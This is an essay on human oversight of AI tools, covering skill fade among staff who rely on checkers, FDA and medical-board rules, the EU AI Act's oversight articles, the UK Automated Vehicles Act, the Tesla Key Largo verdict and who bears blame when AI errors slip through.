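If staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The untrained contribution is 0.25. A weak checker adds 2.25 and a strong one 16.

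Suppose the staff's skill is 5.12. With the weak checker, the total is 7.62, so d′ is 2.76 and they catch 86.8% of errors. If their skill fell to 0.48, they would catch 53%. With the strong checker, the same loss of skill would reduce detection only from 99.9% to 99.3%. An organization with a strong checker therefore has little reason to pay for skill while the checker works. The table shows how much skill each organization in the model chooses to keep, and what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

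| | Weak checker | Intermediate checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Staff skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

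These figures are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the underlying values rather than estimating them from any workplace. They also assume that the staff and the checker supply independent evidence, that the staff use the checker's evidence fully and without automation bias, and that everyone knows at once when the checker fails. The 21.5% for the strong checker is the worst case, after a very long spell without a failure. Averaged over simulated failures, its staff catch about 28% of errors at first. The result would also weaken if a little training could maintain skill, or if a better tool made expert judgment more valuable.

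There is limited evidence that real skills fade in this way. Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study as the closest observation, but acknowledge that it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients. They don't discuss the Norwegian or Japanese results. As a better test, they propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly measuring how well each team works without it.

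Over the long run, the organization with the strong checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but it misses more during failures (41.3% compared with 23.0%). Requiring it to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15%, but its total cost would still be about a third lower than with the intermediate checker. In this example, the best way to protect against failures is to use the better checker and pay for practice, rather than keep a worse checker so that people are forced to maintain their skills.

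### What an organization would have to measure

An organization that relies on its staff as a fallback needs to know how many errors they must catch without AI, how quickly their ability to catch errors fades, and how long retraining takes to help.

An organization can measure its staff's current ability by testing them without the tool on new cases with known answers. The test should count false alarms as well as misses, and it should use the kinds of cases staff would face if the tool failed. If a tool stops working because a hospital has bought a new scanner, a test on images from the old scanner will be too easy.

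Suppose the hospital wants staff to catch 80% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of sound cases. This requires a d′ of 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, and a d′² of 6.18. Subtracting the 0.25 that an untrained person would contribute leaves a required skill of 5.93.

To find out how fast skill fades, the hospital must repeat the test and record how much unaided work each person has done between tests. Small tests are too imprecise for this. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases measures the intermediate organization's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. They calculate that its skill would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice. The hospital would need larger tests, longer intervals between them or results pooled across many people.

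The time that retraining takes determines how much spare skill the staff need. If a share s of their skill survives each month, and new training first helps t months after the tool fails, then

skill needed at the start = required skill / sᵗ⁻¹

If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and face a four-month wait, they need a starting skill of 5.93/0.9³, or 8.14, which is enough to catch 89% of errors when the tool fails. If they started at exactly 80%, they would catch only 69% by the last month before the training helped. The table shows the detection rate they would need at the start to stay at or above 80%. The monthly losses are invented, since nobody has measured them for this kind of work.

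| Months until new training helps | 5% of skill lost per month | 10% of skill lost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 85% | 89% |
| 8 | 91% | 97% |
| 12 | 95% | 99.7% |

Training already under way reduces the reserve needed, as does any practice staff get working without the tool. But a plan to start retraining after a failure doesn't help with cases that arrive before the training takes effect.

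Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules by setting a minimum amount of unaided checking, testing people regularly without the tool, and supervising anyone who falls below the minimum until they recover. They would also test the tool by itself on current cases, because staff can't take over from it if nobody notices that it has failed.

A hospital that can't maintain a large reserve of skill could postpone cases that can safely wait, bring in outside experts or accept more false alarms until the tool works again. In the model, letting staff with the strong checker flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the share of errors they catch at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

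## Who is responsible when the check fails?

When a checker misses an error, someone has to answer to the person it harmed. Suppose a doctor signs the AI-written note with the invented aspirin allergy, and a colleague then withholds aspirin during a heart attack. The doctor had to check the note, and she will probably take the blame. But the company that made the scribe could have programmed it to mark the patient's answer as inaudible, and the hospital could have displayed the transcript beside the note. Who must check, who takes the blame and who could have prevented the error are separate questions. A rule that names a human checker settles only the first, though in practice the checker often takes the blame too, because their name is on the record.

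### Advice that a clinician can review

The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, but a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, dates from January 29, 2026. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four of these conditions:

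- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Mammography programs analyze images, so they are devices no matter how easy their answers are to check. The last condition matters for software such as a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. In the FDA's example, the program identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's record matches them and indicates any missing data. It also describes in plain language how its developers built and tested it.

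Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the last condition. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time for an independent review and is more prone to automation bias. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few standard measurements, but the same program would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

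The review condition fits the evidence that people check better when they have time and something to check against. But it covers only what the software makes possible. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must detect. A program could display all the recommended information, and its users could still miss most of its mistakes.

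Under the exemption, the clinician's review also replaces the regulator's. The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson told Law360 that Congress saw no need to regulate such software because physicians still made the decision and state medical boards already oversaw them.

### What the medical boards expect

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline physicians, adopted a policy on AI titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The policy states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm that results.

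Under this policy, a physician who follows an AI's recommendation needs her own rationale, even if the patient does well. If she rejects the recommendation, she should document why. The policy would not ban algorithms that are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but she should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its answer and explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. She must also check any records the AI writes.

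The policy is advice to the state boards, which make their own rules. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* likewise states that the board will continue to hold licensees responsible for the care they provide.

This position is harder to defend because junior clinicians in one study missed most of a model's invented statements. Ashoo, who contrasts the policy with that study, divides checking an AI's answer into three steps. The physician has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but the other two may require the physician to repeat most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

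American courts generally judge a physician by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. In the study of draft replies to patients, most physicians missed each flawed draft, so a physician who missed one could argue that she had done as well as her peers. If a court agreed, the injured patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the software company. Whether the company is liable when a physician made the final decision was still debated in 2024, according to JD Supra.

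When hospitals and insurers choose AI tools, the federation's policy asks them to train physicians, give them performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. But the boards have authority over physicians, not over tools. They can discipline a doctor who missed an error, but they can't make the hospital measure how often its doctors miss them. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the clinicians reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors. The sample is tiny and comes from another legal system, but the complaint is plausible in American hospitals too.

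The policy also assumes that a physician is involved, which would not always be true in the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) has since announced a workgroup to revisit the policy, particularly for AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

### What European law asks of makers and users

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, spreads the duties more widely. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software used in hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the Commission's online edition of the Act, covers the makers of such systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the people who do so to

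- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organizations that use the systems, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

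Article 14 specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a public place. Before an organization acts on an identification by one of these systems, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, border control, migration or asylum, which are among the most likely uses of the technology.

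None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text. Articles 14 and 26 keep their wording but now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

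Systems that go on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older diagnostic program without ever coming under Article 26. Cars are also outside both articles because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-safety laws.

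Even when the articles apply, it won't be obvious what counts as compliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a maker can warn doctors about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many notes each doctor must sign in an hour. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which might include enough time, but it doesn't specify how much. Awareness alone is a weak protection, since flawed advice misled even physicians with training in AI.

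*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hospital has a trained reviewer and that the software has a stop button, but many of the arrangements in which clinicians missed most errors would pass it. An experiment with planted errors would show which errors the reviewer catches, and regulators would probably need one for the most dangerous uses.

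### When the car is driving

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control a vehicle while an authorized self-driving feature is controlling it. Under section 47, this person commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle drives. Instead, the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and is named on a public register.

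The Act lists exceptions to this protection, and for other purposes the user is still liable as a driver. A user who ignores the car's request to take over also loses the protection when the time allowed for responding runs out. The Act concerns criminal offenses, while a 2018 British law makes insurers compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself. The protection did not take effect when the Act passed. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

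A US jury had to divide the responsibility after a fatal crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

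The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who was pressing the accelerator and overriding the car's speed control. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the news site Electrek.

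Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending before the federal appeals court in Atlanta in July 2026, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that month. The Chamber opposes any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on Tesla's $43 million. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce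 it.

A jury can find that McGee was mostly to blame for looking away and also that Tesla should have expected drivers to look away and designed for it, so the foundation's point about the driver doesn't settle much. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment is a separate question, and the appeals court could cut the $200 million in punitive damages without changing Tesla's 33% share of the blame.

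British and American law conflict less here than they seem to. Autopilot requires constant supervision, so in Britain McGee would have been an ordinary driver with no immunity. The British Act makes responsibility clear in advance, but only for cars that the government has authorized to drive themselves. Most automated driving today involves a person who is supposed to be watching. For those cases, the American verdict offers a way to hold the maker partly responsible when people watch badly, which the Act's immunity does not. But this way is slow, and more than seven years after the crash, the parties still don't know who will pay what.

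### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the pattern that Tesla's critics see in such cases. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame for a failure over which she had little control. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the mistakes of operators and pilots and gave less attention to the systems that had shaped those mistakes.

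The table applies the three questions to two crashes and to the invented aspirin allergy.

| Failure | Who had to check | Who took the blame | Who else could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | The operator | The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment; prosecutors brought no charges against Uber | Uber, by keeping a second operator or the Volvo's own emergency braking |
| Key Largo, 2019 | The driver | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%), subject to appeal | Tesla, by restricting where Autopilot works or monitoring drivers more closely |
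| Aspirin allergy in a note | The doctor who signed | Probably the doctor | The scribe's maker and the hospital |

The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's argument. The operator could have prevented it by paying attention, so she was not blamed for something beyond her control. But Uber's decisions made her lapse more likely and more dangerous, and she alone faced criminal punishment. The Key Largo case shows that the person nearest the failure doesn't always take all the blame. The aspirin allergy case may come closest to the pattern Elish describes, since the doctor saw nothing odd in the note and had no recording to compare it with.

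Ben Green is more concerned with what happens before anything goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they call for. He also concluded that the policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the human who reviews it. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the proposal.

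Utah defended the prescription pilot to its medical licensing board on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every refill, which is the kind of answer Green has in mind. The FDA's exemption raises a similar concern, since one reason no regulator examines the software is that a clinician can review its advice. The European articles are less open to this criticism because Article 14 treats human oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements. A maker therefore can't substitute a human reviewer for an accurate system.

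Defenders of human oversight can reply that removing the named person might leave nobody accountable. A patient can ask a physician why she followed the AI, ask her to reconsider, and complain to her licensing board. If responsibility were spread among a hospital, a software company and the company's data suppliers, each could blame the others. Personal responsibility also gives people a reason to check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers delegate without checking because they bear too little of the loss from errors.

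This reply is persuasive that someone should be answerable, but it doesn't follow that the same person should bear the whole loss. A physician can explain a decision and reverse it while the hospital pays for an error she had no realistic chance of finding. The named party also doesn't have to be an individual, since the British register will name companies. More blame makes a worker more careful only if care would reveal the error. Otherwise, it would do more good to blame whoever can change the software or the working conditions.

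Blame can also change what the checker does. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. They read written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Still, a radiologist who expected such verdicts would have a reason to act on every flag, even those she believed were false, because overruling the AI would expose her to more blame than agreeing with it. The hospital would then get more false alarms and less independent judgment.

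### Human review only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) suggest a smaller role for people. The AI would decide first, and a human expert would review the decision only if someone appealed, much as higher courts review the judgments of lower ones. They apply the idea to organ allocation, fertility care and hospital readmission. The reviewer could consider facts about the person that the AI lacked because they are hard to quantify, and most decisions would need no human time.

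An invented example shows why this could be efficient. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 requests for a treatment. It refuses 200, of which 20 should have been approved, and approves 800, of which 20 should have been refused. If half of the people it wrongly refused and a tenth of those it rightly refused then appeal, the reviewer sees 28 cases, ten of which are real errors. More than one in three of these cases is an error, compared with one in 25 among all the decisions. People search more carefully when errors are common, so the reviewer should find a larger share of the errors among the appealed cases.

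But she can correct at most ten of the 40 errors. Nobody appeals an approval, and half of the wrongly refused patients never complain, perhaps because they are too ill or don't know that they can. Appeals also require people to know that an AI was involved. Article 26 will require organizations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions about them, but only from December 2027.

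The appeal model therefore suits decisions that disappoint someone who can recognize the mistake. It works badly for missed diagnoses, because a woman whose cancer the software overlooked receives good news and has no reason to appeal until she develops symptoms. Similarly, when an AI allocates an organ to the wrong patient, the one who should have received it may never find out. Appeals also come too late when an automated car has only a second to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

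Appeal courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, because the trial judge heard the witnesses. An expert who deferred to an AI in the same way would leave many of its errors uncorrected. She would do better to decide the case herself, preferably before seeing the AI's decision.
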